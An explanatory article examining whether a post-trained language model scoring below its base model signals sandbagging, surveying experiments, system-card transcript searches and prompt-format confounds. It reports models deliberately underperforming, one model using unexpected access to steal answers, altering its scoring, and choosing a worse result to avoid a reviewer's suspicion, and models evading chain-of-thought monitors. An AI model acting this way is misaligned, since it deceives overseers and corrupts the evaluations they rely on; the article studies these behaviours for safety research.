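# When a post-trained language model scores below its own base model: is it evidence of sandbagging?

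## What is a base-versus-post-trained gap, and why might it suggest sandbagging?

Large language models are trained in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The result is the base model, which continues whatever document it is given. If the document is an exam question, the base model may write the answer, or it may write more questions, since exams usually have several. All later training is called post-training. It produces the post-trained model, which answers questions, follows instructions and refuses some requests.

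A post-trained model sometimes scores lower on a test than the base model it came from. Post-training may have damaged the model, or the two models may not have been given equivalent tests. A more worrying possibility is that the post-trained model is underperforming on purpose, which AI safety researchers call sandbagging.

Post-training differs between developers, but most use overlapping methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers written by people or earlier models. Anthropic mentions in its early 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 learned from transcripts of older models early in its training. Preference training pushes the model towards answers that human or automated raters like better. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds, for instance when its code passes the tests. Safety training teaches it,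 among other things, to refuse harmful requests. All of these methods start from the model's weights, the numbers set during pre-training, and adjust them.

Pre-training and post-training are less distinct than their names suggest. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe their own base model, which they pre-trained in five stages. The second stage added question-and-answer and instruction-following data, and the third added records resembling those of a software agent at work. The model's single-attempt success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to repair, rose from 10.15% after the second stage to 27.30% after the third. The third stage also lengthened the text that the model could take in, so the new data may not explain the whole rise. A base model of 2026 may well have been trained on many instructions,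 and examples of following them, before post-training begins.

### Scores, abilities and what hangs on them

A capability evaluation tests whether a model could do a task if it were trying to. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, gave this usual definition in his mid-2023 post *When can we trust model evaluations?* and distinguished it from an alignment evaluation, which tests whether the model would try. For example, a capability evaluation might test whether a model could copy itself to other servers, while an alignment evaluation might test whether it would ever talk people out of shutting it down.

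Developers widely use evaluations of dangerous capabilities to trigger their conditional safety plans, as *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) notes. If a model scores lower than it should, it may be released with too few safeguards, and neither its users nor outside inspectors will understand the risk. For this reason, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has made detecting sandbagging a key focus of one of its teams. Developers know about the general problem of low scores. In a safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one developer promises to test its models with the tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it act) that a hostile user might add. The review gave that developer 25% for its description of how it does this.

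The precaution makes sense because a model's score depends on how it is tested as well as on its ability. In Anthropic's risk report, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a 427-fold speedup on a test of speeding up low-level code when it used a new scaffold, more than double its result in the standard setup. Anthropic's threshold was 300-fold, so the same model cleared it with one scaffold and fell short with the other, and nobody supposes that it was hiding anything. The score also depends on how successes are counted. Qin and colleagues gave one base model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, eight attempts at each SWE-bench problem. On average it solved 7.38% of problems per attempt, but it solved 24.20% at least once and none all eight times. An evaluator worried about a patient attacker would take the 24.20% as the model's ability.

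Elicitation is how evaluators try to close the gap between a model's score and its ability, using better prompts, better tools, or extra training meant to bring out what the model can already do. There is no natural point at which to stop. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (January 2025) raises the possibility that a model would do a task best with a strategy humans don't use, in which case training it to imitate human demonstrations would understate its ability.

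### Underperformance and strategy

*An Introduction to AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2024) defines sandbagging as "strategic underperformance on an evaluation". Showing that a model underperformed requires quite different evidence from showing that it did so strategically.

A system underperforms when it exhibits significantly less capability than it actually has. The post defines actual capability as the best performance the system can achieve with the best elicitation techniques now available. Since nobody can try every technique, the post also gives rougher stand-ins, such as what a well-resourced actor could get out of the system in a given time, or what the system can do after further training that costs less than 1% of the original training. According to the post, it can be unclear whether fine-tuning draws out an ability or teaches it.

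Underperformance is strategic if it happens because the developer or the AI system itself expects to benefit from it. The post illustrates both cases with an imaginary company, WordMill. In the first, WordMill knows which persuasion test the regulator uses and fine-tunes its model to fail it, which is developer sandbagging. In the second, WordMill fine-tunes a model to value profit, and the training documents happen to mention that evaluations are expensive and that models must stay below certain thresholds. The model detects when it is being evaluated, infers that a low score serves profit, and answers badly. This is sandbagging by the system, even if WordMill never wanted it.

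A model can also underperform by accident. For example, a new model's pre-training data might include a website's transcripts of weaker models answering a well-known exam. The new model learns to predict text like that, so it repeats their mistakes. A little fine-tuning would probably fix this. The low score isn't sandbagging, because neither the developer nor the model caused it on purpose, even if one of them stood to gain from it.

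A reader commenting on *An Introduction to AI Sandbagging* doubted that this distinction is real. The reader suggested that the model fine-tuned to fail the regulator's test and the model that picked up wrong answers by accident might look the same internally, so one technical fix would work for both. That seems right for recovering the ability, but less convincing for deciding what to do next. Accidental errors in the data call for cleaner data, whereas a developer whose model lowers its scores to get past an inspection has reason to distrust everything else the model does. According to the definition's footnotes, proving what a developer or a system believed may be hard in practice.

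Researchers often study models that are easier to build than ones that sandbag strategically. Taylor and colleagues use password-locked models, which they train to underperform unless a certain string appears in the prompt. Supplying the password shows that the model still has the ability. Their rules require a sandbagging model to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one task. But a model trained this way may not be pursuing any goal, and Taylor and colleagues say it is an imperfect proxy for strategic sandbagging.

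### The gap, and the case for taking it seriously

The gap is the base model's score minus the post-trained model's score on the same task. If a base model answers 62% of a set of virology questions correctly and its post-trained version answers 45%, the gap is 17 percentage points. If the post-trained model had scored 70%, the gap would be minus 8 points and would give no reason to suspect sandbagging.

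A gap compares two scores, whereas underperformance compares a score with an ability. A little algebra connects them. Write *B* for the base model's score, *P* for the post-trained model's score, and *A* for what the post-trained model would score if evaluators could draw out everything it has. Then

*B* − *P* = (*B* − *A*) + (*A* − *P*).

The first bracket is ability that post-training removed. The second is ability that the post-trained model still has but did not show. An evaluator sees *B* and *P* but not *A*, so the 17-point gap in the virology example can be split in different ways. If *A* is 62, all 17 points are unshown ability. If *A* is 50, post-training removed 12 points and only 5 went unshown. If *A* is 70, 25 points went unshown, and the gap understates the unshown ability.

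*P* is hard to interpret on its own, so an evaluator looking for sandbagging needs another score to compare it with. Hubinger pointed out that a plain test involves no training that would penalise wrong answers, so a model that can tell it is being tested can give whatever answers suit it. Other companies' models are poor comparisons because they differ in size, data and much else. When METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, measured what post-training had added to GPT-4, it left out GPT-4 Turbo because that model probably came from a different base, which might have explained any difference in scores. The post-trained model's own base avoids this problem because the two share the same architecture and pre-training, and post-training starts from the base's weights.

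There is also some reason to think that post-training hides more of what a model has learned than it erases. *DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen1.5 checkpoints at three sizes that had gone through the same safety training but had different histories. Those with earlier exposure to harmful material generally kept hazardous concepts more accessible in their internal representations, although their outward behaviour was equally safe. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2026) found that training a general model to reason at length masked its safety mechanisms without removing them. Neither result is about test scores, but both make it less likely that a large drop in score after post-training means the model has lost the knowledge.

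If either model has a motive to sandbag, it should also be the post-trained one. A base model was trained only to predict text. It can write as a schemer if the document calls for one, but that character disappears when the document changes, and no training has given the model a lasting goal that a high score could endanger. Post-training introduces a persistent character and a history of rewarded outcomes. In the WordMill story, fine-tuning gave the model its interest in profit.

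Finally, developers post-train models largely to make them better at useful work, so a drop in score is the opposite of what they intend. Anthropic argues in its risk report that Opus 4.6 is unlikely to be able to sandbag on mathematics and software engineering, because it was trained to perform well on such tasks, but finds sandbagging harder to rule out on tests of the capacity for sabotage. A model might improve on its base nearly everywhere and fall well below it only on tests where a high score would bring restrictions. The knowledge was in the weights before post-training and is probably still there, and post-training introduced an incentive to hide it. Sandbagging would explain the whole pattern, so by this argument it should be among the first explanations an evaluator considers.

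### Where the argument comes from

Nobody seems to have published the argument in that form. It is a reconstruction, from parts that appeared separately over about three years.

Hubinger's mid-2023 post raises the worry that models might game ordinary tests, but his remedy is to fine-tune the model on the task in question, which doesn't involve the base model. In a March 2024 report, METR compared the raw pre-trained GPT-4 with two post-trained releases, but its purpose was to measure how much post-training adds.

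The nearest thing to an explicit statement of the argument is a 2024 forum post, *Run evals on base models too*. *Run evals on base models too* criticized Google DeepMind for running its capability evaluations only on models that had been through reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback. Such training, the post argued, can teach a model to stop displaying a capability without guaranteeing that the capability is gone. Its analogy was a chess program whose trainers reward it for putting up a good fight and punish it for winning. A quick test would rate the program far below the version from before this training, yet it would need most of its chess knowledge to put up a good fight and still lose. The gap would reflect hidden ability but not strategy, because the trainers' rewards are enough to produce it even if the program has no goals.

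Replies to the post raised further objections. One commenter thought the worry was mostly mistaken for software engineering and similar skills, which developers want and train for, but reasonable for weapons and cybercrime, where a model might refuse or not try hard. The same commenter preferred to compare against a helpful-only model, which is post-trained to do as well as it can, without safety restrictions. Another predicted that base models would consistently do worse than post-trained ones on the tasks that labs care about. If so, a base model's score will often be too low to reveal sandbagging, which would help explain why evaluation reports leave it out.

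Comparisons with the base model are still largely absent. In early 2026, Anthropic argued from what its model's training had rewarded that sandbagging was unlikely to distort its capability results, but it did not compare the model with its base model. Qin and colleagues observed in October 2026 that evaluators test models on long, interactive tasks almost exclusively after post-training. So nobody has measured *B*, the base model's score, for many of the abilities that matter most to safety plans.

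### What the argument assumes

Inferring sandbagging from a gap requires that the base model is not itself holding back. Its score also comes from a plain test of the kind Hubinger distrusted, so the reason for believing it has to come from how the model was trained. If the base model is holding back, *B* is too low and the gap shrinks, perhaps to nothing, even though the hidden ability is unchanged.

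The evaluator must also measure both models in a way that makes *B* and *P* comparable. A base model completes documents, while a post-trained model answers messages, so a test designed for one may put the other at a disadvantage. Such a measurement error can create a gap between the scores or hide one.

For the gap to suggest sandbagging, ordinary post-training must also not have lowered the score by itself. It can do so by damaging the model's ability, but also by changing how the model answers. A model that has learned to decline questions about viruses, or to answer them vaguely, may retain all of its base model's knowledge and still score 45%. A model that is concealing its knowledge could get the same score.

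## Have post-trained models been caught underperforming on purpose?

How strongly a gap suggests sandbagging depends partly on how often models sandbag. Models can underperform when told to, and some have done so in invented scenarios that gave them a reason. But testers who searched the records of real evaluations found no clear case of a model hiding an ability on its own initiative.

These results are evidence of different things, so they can't simply be added together. A model that fails a test when told to can fail convincingly, but it might never choose to. If it fails because of a threat in a made-up document, that reveals something about its inclinations, though perhaps only within that story. Unprompted sandbagging in an ordinary test would be the most direct evidence that post-trained models sometimes score below their base models on purpose.

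### Models told or trained to underperform

Van der Weij and colleagues, who defined sandbagging in *An Introduction to AI Sandbagging*, also ran some of the earliest experiments on it. In 2024 they prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects while answering general questions as usual, and both models could do it. They also had some success getting models to aim for a particular score. A sandbagging model could therefore score a few points below its base model instead of dropping to random guessing, and an evaluator might expect a drop of about that size from ordinary training damage.

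In Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024), researchers trained a model to sandbag instead of prompting it to. They trained it to work at full capacity on harmless tasks but hold back on dangerous ones in some situations, such as when a trigger phrase was missing. They then tested whether the sandbagging would survive further training that taught the model not to hide its abilities. On a dangerous-capability evaluation, the model reached 36.1% of its normal performance after the sandbagging training and 95.6% after the further training. The recovery is encouraging, but the model had only just been trained to sandbag, and one with its own reason to hide an ability might be harder to retrain.

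By 2026, sandbagging on request had become hard to detect. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model can underperform on purpose without being detected in adversarial tests, where OpenAI pushes it to evade monitoring. OpenAI's monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Astra controls this text better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information in it.

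OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions in its alignment tests overall. The findings therefore give little reason to think Astra sandbags when nobody asks it to. But finding no sign of sandbagging in Astra's reasoning is less reassuring than it would have been with an earlier model.

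### Models given a reason to underperform

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, has studied models that had a motive to fail but were not told to. In late 2024 it gave several models multiplication problems and a document describing the consequences of their scores. In one version of the document, a high score would lead the developer to remove the model's arithmetic ability. In the other, the model had reason to do well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 99% of the problems correctly when it had reason to do well and 34% when it had reason to do badly. OpenAI's o1 fell from 82% to 62%.

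Apollo compared each model with itself, which is more informative than comparing it with its base model. In the earlier equation, Sonnet's ability *A* was at least 99% and its score *P* was 34%, so it scored at least 65 points below its ability. Damage from post-training can't explain the difference, because the same weights produced both scores.

The motive is harder to establish. In 2025, Apollo and OpenAI jointly ran similar tests, in which a model learned that doing too well on chemistry questions would prevent its deployment. OpenAI's o3 sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose, but the researchers traced some of the underperformance to the model guessing what the grader wanted. A model that reads about a score limit may take it as a hint that the tester wants a low score. Its wrong answers would still be deliberate, but it would be trying to please the tester rather than protect itself,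 and it would have no reason to underperform on a test without such a hint.

Real evaluations rarely include a statement that success will be punished. A model could still infer this from what it learned in training, as the imaginary WordMill model did, but Apollo's results show only that some models will underperform on purpose when they are told.

### Searches of real test runs

UK AISI searched its past test runs for unprompted sandbagging. It found soft refusals, meaning partial or less detailed answers given for safety reasons, but no sandbagging.

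Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the report on abilities and safety released with the model, describes a search for sandbagging in a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability evaluations. The transcripts came from two partly trained snapshots of the model, the final version, and a helpful-only version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each one for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy, unhelpfulness, or any sign that Opus 4.6 had considered them. A researcher then reviewed every transcript with a sandbagging score above zero, and any others rated at least 3 out of 10 for being concerning. The researcher found no explicit sandbagging.

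A search like this works best when the model writes down what it is doing. Anthropic thinks current models are unlikely to sandbag consistently without sometimes stating the intention, but concedes that sufficiently subtle, unstated sandbagging could easily escape the check. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that developers should count on models continuing to state such intentions, and suspects that they will stop when it matters most.

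For simple tests, Mowshowitz's doubt seems more convincing than Anthropic's position, because a model doesn't need an elaborate plan to pick the wrong option in a multiple-choice test. Anthropic's position has some merit when a model would need such a plan. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* argues that Opus 4.6 can do only limited thinking outside its written reasoning, so it would struggle to work through an elaborate plan without leaving traces.

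Anthropic's other check on Opus 4.6 compared scores from different training snapshots instead of relying on what the model wrote. If the model had started sandbagging partway through training, its scores on some tasks should have fallen from one snapshot to a later one. Anthropic looked for tasks where an earlier snapshot's 30th-percentile score was higher than a later snapshot's 70th-percentile score. Eight of about 200 tasks met this condition.

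Six of the eight drops had ordinary explanations:

- Three were on tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, where later snapshots often refused. The helpful-only version did not refuse and scored highly.
- Two were on AI research tasks that every snapshot did well on, and where models were prone to exploit flaws in the scoring.
- One was on a cybersecurity task, where Anthropic blamed a quirk in how the model behaved with shorter contexts. The quirk did not affect success rates when the model had a longer context.

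The remaining two drops were also on weapons-related tasks, but the model almost never refused those. Anthropic had no clear explanation for these drops. A cursory investigation suggested harmless variation in the model's behaviour, and Anthropic did not find the drops concerning, though it said it would keep watching for more. With so many tasks, and as few as five trials on some, two drops could be chance. But a high score on these tasks could lead to restrictions, so the two drops fit the suspicious pattern better than the other six.

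This is the closest any of these searches came to measuring the gap, and it suggests that when a score falls during training, the cause is usually more ordinary than sandbagging. As a precaution, Anthropic also bases its capability assessment on the scores of all the snapshots it tested, so if the model began sandbagging late in training, an earlier snapshot's high score would still count. The snapshots it lists do not include the base model.

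### The twenty transcripts from Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic repeated the transcript search on Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that it had released only to selected partners because of its skill at cyberattacks. The model's *System Card* (2026) covers another 1,000 transcripts. These were all 403 transcripts from the final model's non-biological evaluations and a random sample of 597 from biological evaluations of a helpful-only version. After automated grading, a researcher reviewed the 20 that scored above low thresholds for sandbagging or for being concerning. All 20 came from the final model's work on AI research tasks.

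| What the model did | Cases | Effect on its score |
|---|---|---|
| Found a way to cheat but declined to use it | 4 | Lower, sometimes zero |
| Considered cheating and went ahead | 2 | Higher |
| Kept to its original instructions when later messages urged it to do more | 4 | Probably lower |
| Submitted a good answer, then announced a refusal | 5 | None |
| Refused at once | 1 | Presumably lower |
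| Altered the scoring to give itself perfect marks | 2 | Higher |
| Nothing notable: the grader saw only part of a long transcript | 2 | None known |
| Chose a worse result to look less suspicious | 1 | Still a pass |

The counts add up to 21, so one transcript probably appears under two descriptions.

In the four cases where the model declined to cheat, it knowingly submitted a worse answer, which would look like sandbagging from the score alone. Its reasoning showed that it was trying to respect the purpose of the task. A version of the same model that was willing to cheat would have scored higher. A gap in scores can therefore be deliberate even when the model has no bad intent and has lost no ability.

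Anthropic classed only the last case as possible sandbagging. Mythos Preview had to train a model and submit predictions for a separate test set. It used access that Anthropic had not expected it to use to find the correct answers and the scoring code, then built several unfairly accurate sets of predictions. The best had an error close to zero. In its reasoning, the model noted that a near-perfect result might look suspicious if a person checked it. After some indecision, it submitted a set with an error of 0.89, which was still good enough to pass.

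Anthropic does not consider this a central example of sandbagging, because the model's stated aim was to avoid suspicion of cheating, not to look less capable. A comment in the scoring code also described this kind of exploit as an interesting capability to observe, which the model took as a possible sign that it was allowed. Anthropic still found the behaviour concerning and had not seen it in similar tests of earlier Claude models, perhaps because those models found fewer opportunities to cheat.

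The case is worrying mainly because the model chose a worse result to influence what a reviewer would think, which a sandbagging model would also have to do. But it is weak evidence that a post-trained model scoring below its base is sandbagging. The model was passing a test with stolen answers, so its score overstated its ability, and behavior like this would not push a post-trained model's score below its base model's.

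An automated grader found no sandbagging in 597 random biological transcripts, but they came from the helpful-only version of the model, so they are weaker evidence about the released one. If the grader catches every case, a sandbagging rate above about 0.5% is unlikely in the helpful-only version. Anthropic had a good reason to use that version, since models with safety training often refuse biological questions. But the released model was trained differently and might have a motive to sandbag that the helpful-only version lacks.

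Searches can also miss sandbagging because it looks like incompetence. Anthropic's risk report describes an exercise in which an automated auditor examined models that researchers had prompted to behave oddly. It identified seven of the ten odd behaviors. One that it missed was passively holding back on research work, which the report says could be confused with ordinary weakness.

In September 2026, Anthropic also reported that its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 had found no sandbagging, although the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often followed some instructions to assert things it knew to be false. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published later that month, rates the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, which is a broader judgement than one about sandbagging.

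### What training rewards

An evaluator can also ask whether a model could still sandbag on a given test after its training. Anthropic uses this reasoning to argue that Opus 4.6 is unlikely to sandbag on mathematics and software engineering. A model that held back during reinforcement learning would earn less reward, so training would push it to try harder. Over many tasks, a general habit of holding back should disappear.

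The weak point is one Hubinger raised about plain tests. A model that can tell a test from a training task might try hard only in training. Opus 4.6 sometimes reasons explicitly about whether it is being trained or tested, about as much as its predecessor did. But to use this strategy undetected, it would have to tell the two apart correctly nearly every time, and Anthropic reports that it still occasionally gets dates wrong or deletes files by accident, often in the kind of work it was most heavily trained for. A model that makes such mistakes would probably have revealed its sandbagging at some point.

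Even on well-trained subjects, models sometimes give answers that they have just worked out to be wrong. During training, Opus 4.6 occasionally decided that one answer to a mathematics or science question was correct, then gave another after loops of confused or distressed-seeming reasoning. Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing". The model has no evident incentive to score lower, though a transcript might alarm an evaluator looking for sandbagging.

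Sabotage evaluations test whether a model could undermine the people and systems overseeing it. The argument from rewards doesn't cover them, because Anthropic trained the model neither for nor against doing well on these or similar tests. Anthropic also points out that a model disposed to sabotage would have a clearer reason to hide that disposition than a model skilled at virology would have to hide its skill.

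For these evaluations, Anthropic relies on a broader argument that Opus 4.6 is unlikely to have harmful goals. The model's training tasks were too narrow to reward seeking power, and similar earlier models showed no such goals in wide use. When Anthropic's researchers deliberately tried to create misaligned models, the models tended to behave inconsistently or confess readily, and one kept its objective secret only after intensive extra training. This evidence makes sandbagging on sabotage tests less likely, but it doesn't show that any particular low score is genuine. Anthropic concluded that one of its two sabotage evaluations had clearly failed to draw out what Opus 4.6 could do, and it put no confidence in the result.

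Tests of weapons-related biology probably fall somewhere in between. Developers want their models to be good at biology in general, but they have little reason to reward skill at making weapons, and safety training often rewards declining to help. Training rewards are therefore the strongest evidence against sandbagging in coding and mathematics, where a high score is least likely to threaten the model's prospects, and weaker evidence on the tests where a gap would be most alarming. Sandbagging should be far down the list of explanations when a post-trained model scores below its base on coding problems, but it is much harder to rule out on these grounds when the gap is in virology.

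### Comparisons with the base model

None of these studies compared a post-trained model's score with its base model's. Van der Weij and colleagues and Apollo varied the prompt, Anthropic's 2024 experiment varied the training, and the search for falling scores in Opus 4.6 compared later snapshots with earlier ones. Anthropic, at least, had the base models. It retrained the base versions of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview to check whether their written reasoning contained hidden codes, and tested the retrained models on mathematics. It has not reported giving either base model the dangerous-capability tests on which it looked for sandbagging. There is therefore no record of how often a gap between a base model and its post-trained version has turned out to be deliberate.

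## Are the two models being given the same test?

Changing only the prompt can create or remove most of a gap between the two models. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) gave the base and post-trained versions of Llama3-70B the same grade-school mathematics problems. The base model scored 32.7 percentage points higher with no worked examples in the prompt, but only 3.9 points higher with eight. Neither model's weights changed, so lost ability can't explain the 28.8-point difference.

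Suppose each model has a score that it would get in a format that suits it. The format that the evaluator actually uses costs the post-trained model *p* points and the base model *b* points. Then

measured gap = fair gap + *p* − *b*.

In the imaginary virology test from earlier, the gap was 17 points. If the format lowered the post-trained model's score by 12 points and the base model's by 2, the fair gap is 7. If those reductions were swapped, the fair gap is 27. Giving both models the same prompt doesn't make *p* and *b* equal, because the two models have learned to respond to different kinds of text.

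### Worked examples and chat templates

A base model may follow a bare question with another question instead of an answer. Evaluators usually address this with few-shot prompting, in which they put several solved questions before the real one, all in the same format, so that the most likely continuation is another answer in that format. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel et al., 2026) compared test set-ups on 26 small base models, preferring those whose scores rose steadily during training, were clearly above chance and ranked the models consistently. By those criteria, prompts with five solved examples did better than prompts with none in 70% of comparisons.

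A post-trained model is trained to use a chat template, a set of markers that show where the user's message begins and ends and where the reply should start. Even so, using the template can lower its score. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested six models on 200 mathematics questions with and without the template, keeping the wording fixed, and all six were less accurate with it. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French models, also found that some instruction-tuned models did better on certain tasks without the template.

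Evaluators can also get a template wrong. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025) criticises a popular testing toolkit for starting chat models' replies with "Let's think step by step" on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. Qwen 3 models learned to reason between special thinking markers, and this prompt prevents them from doing so. Even one missing marker can ruin a test. *Ambient LLMs* (2026) notes that Llama-3.1-8B produces degenerate output when the prompt lacks the marker that opened every document in its training.

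Examples in the prompt can also mislead a model. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) showed Llama2-70b-Chat a sample layout in which the answer was C. On a set of opinion questions, the model then gave C the highest probability about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt only told it to start with a letter. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a testing standard for base models, guards against this by using five hand-picked examples per task with a balanced spread of correct letters. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) warns that if a score falls as the evaluator adds examples, the model may be doing the task worse, formatting its answers badly, or both.

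### One question, scored in different ways

Gu and colleagues use a school science question as an example. Which material is Earth's core mainly made of: (A) basalt, (B) iron, (C) magma or (D) quartz? Suppose a base model and its post-trained version both know the answer is iron.

In the most common kind of probability scoring, the evaluator gives the model a question with four lettered options and compares only the probabilities the model assigns to those letters as the next token (a word or part of a word). The model doesn't write anything. After five solved examples, the base model might give the correct answer, B, a probability of 80%, and the evaluator marks it right.

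The post-trained model is about to write "The core is mostly iron, so the answer is B." For the first word, it might give "The" a probability of 93%, "A" 4%, because a few of its possible replies begin "A planet's core", and "B" only 2%. The evaluator ignores "The" and marks the model wrong because "A" has a higher probability than "B".

If the evaluator scores a written answer instead, the post-trained model gets the mark. The base model might write "B", carry on with the next exam question, and answer that one "C", so a program that takes the last letter in the text as the answer will mark it wrong. The post-trained model could also lose the mark by replying "It's mostly iron" to a program that accepts only letters. These probabilities and replies are invented, but they show how either of two models with the same knowledge can score higher than the other.

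Errors of this kind can be large. Wang and colleagues told post-trained models to answer questions from MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, with only a single letter. Llama2-7b-Chat's most likely first letter still differed from its written answer on 51.4% of questions. The model scored 41.0% when graded on its written answers and 34.9% when graded on its most likely first letters. For one version of Mistral 7B, the two scores differed by only 0.4 points.

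In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) started the model's reply for it with a phrase ending in "my answer is:". This raised the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B's score on MMLU from 33.9% to 72.1%, where guessing would give about 25%. A clearer instruction in the prompt alone achieved most of that gain, raising the score to 70.2%. Qwen-2-7B's score barely changed.

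Starting the model's reply for it was first used as an attack, to get models to comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. On a virology test, it might remove refusals along with formatting errors, and someone investigating sandbagging couldn't tell from the higher score which had been the problem.

Another form of probability scoring, called cloze, leaves the options out of the prompt. The evaluator tries "iron", "basalt", "magma" and "quartz" as the text after "Answer:" and picks the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. This helps weaker base models that can't yet use the lettered format. Gu and colleagues tested 15 base models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The weakest eight scored close to chance with lettered options but above chance with cloze. The strongest, Llama3-70B, scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with cloze.

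Cloze scoring requires further choices, because every extra word lowers an answer's probability. A two-word answer whose words each have a probability of 0.3 has a probability of 0.09, so it ranks below a one-word answer with 0.1. Evaluators can correct for this by dividing the logarithm of the probability by the answer's length, or by comparing the answer's probability with and without the question, and either correction can change which option ranks first.

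Publications often report scores without stating such choices. Gu and colleagues found the base version of Llama3-8B listed at 60.2% on ARC-Challenge in one place and 78.6% in another, both with 25 examples. The lower score came from the cloze format and the higher from lettered options. An evaluator who takes a base score from one publication and a post-trained score from another could therefore find an 18-point gap even if post-training had changed nothing.

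### Graders, length limits and room to reason

Mathematics tests usually require a written answer, so a grading program has to decide whether it matches the official one. Munjal and colleagues ran two graders on the same models' answers to Math-500, a set of 500 advanced problems. One grader rejected a correct answer of one quarter because the model used a slightly different typesetting command for the fraction. Both graders rejected a plain "C" where the official answer had brackets and formatting around the letter. Qwen3-8B's base version led its post-trained version by 12.4 points under one grader, but both versions scored 83.0% under the other.

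A limit on reply length hurts whichever model writes more, normally the post-trained one. A model that reaches the limit before answering gets no credit, even if its reasoning is sound. If the limit cuts off one in ten of its correct answers, a model that would have scored 80% scores 72%. Munjal and colleagues stopped their post-trained models at 8,192 tokens, which is plenty for school arithmetic but could be too few for a model that reasons at length about a hard problem.

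Letting the model reason before it answers can matter even more. MedCalc tests clinical calculations, such as working out a dose or a risk score. The post-trained version of Kimi-K2 solved 38.0% of them when asked for a direct answer and 70.1% when asked to think step by step. DeepSeek-V3.1 rose from 40.9% to 65.8%. A model that has to answer at once can't write down the intermediate results that a calculation needs.

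### The January 2026 comparison

These results on Math-500 and MedCalc come from the most direct recent comparison of base and post-trained models. In January 2026, Munjal and colleagues tested eight pairs, ranging in size from Qwen3-0.6B, with 0.6 billion weights, to Kimi-K2, with about a trillion. Each model had 20 attempts at each problem, and the problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct. The table shows the gap in percentage points for four of the pairs. Positive numbers mean the base model did better. GSM8K is the grade-school mathematics test.

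| Test and setting | Qwen3-8B | Llama3-70B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, no examples | 29.7 | 32.7 | 26.7 | 31.2 |
| GSM8K, eight examples | −3.1 | 3.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| MedCalc, direct answer | −3.4 | 29.9 | 22.1 | 38.2 |
| MedCalc, step by step | −4.8 | 6.8 | −2.8 | 6.1 |
| MedCalc, one worked example | 4.6 | 19.1 | 4.2 | 14.6 |
| Math-500, standard grader | 12.4 | −7.2 | −5.4 | −0.4 |
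| Math-500, alternative grader | 0.0 | −3.6 | −3.4 | 0.4 |

Munjal and colleagues conclude that post-trained models depend on particular prompting patterns, while large base models can reason well without them. The table shows how much the prompt matters, but it is weaker evidence that the base models reason better, because the base and post-trained models didn't get the same kind of attempts.

For the base models, the researchers took 20 different first tokens and let the model continue from each, which produced 20 varied answers. For the post-trained models, they drew 20 samples at a temperature of 0.05, where a model nearly always picks the most likely token, so most of those answers were probably nearly identical. If a model has a 15% chance of solving a problem, 20 independent attempts give it a 96% chance of solving it at least once, while 20 copies of one attempt leave it at 15%. The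 researchers leave a comparison using the same sampling method for both to future work.

The method of collecting answers also differed. The post-trained models had to put their reasoning and answer into JSON, a strict data format. The base models could write freely, and a small language model then picked out the first final answer.

Without examples, the post-trained Kimi-K2 scored 67.6% on GSM8K, well below the 84.8% of the post-trained Qwen3-0.6B, a model more than a thousand times smaller. With eight examples, Kimi-K2 scored 95.8% and Qwen3-0.6B scored 85.8%. The smaller model is unlikely to be better at school arithmetic, so a problem with the format or with how answers were read seems a more likely cause of Kimi-K2's low score than a failure of reasoning.

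The MedCalc figures also need some care. The base scores in the direct and step-by-step settings are identical in every category for all eight models, so the change between the two settings comes entirely from the post-trained scores. The base Qwen3-0.6B with one worked example also has the same scores in all seven categories as the base Qwen3-8B without one, which looks like a copying error.

Munjal and colleagues also used Math-Perturb Hard, which alters Math-500 problems so that familiar solution methods stop working. The post-trained Kimi-K2 fell from 94.2% to 76.3% and Llama3-70B from 59.8% to 22.2%. The study gives no base-model scores for the altered problems, so these drops may only mean that the problems are harder. The size of the drop also depended on the grader. Qwen3-14B fell by 38 points with the standard grader and by 16 with the alternative.

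The first row of the table shows four gaps of around 30 points on school arithmetic, a skill nobody would suspect these models of hiding. The same gaps on a virology test would have looked alarming, even though they would have depended just as much on the prompt.

### Why the base score is not a ceiling

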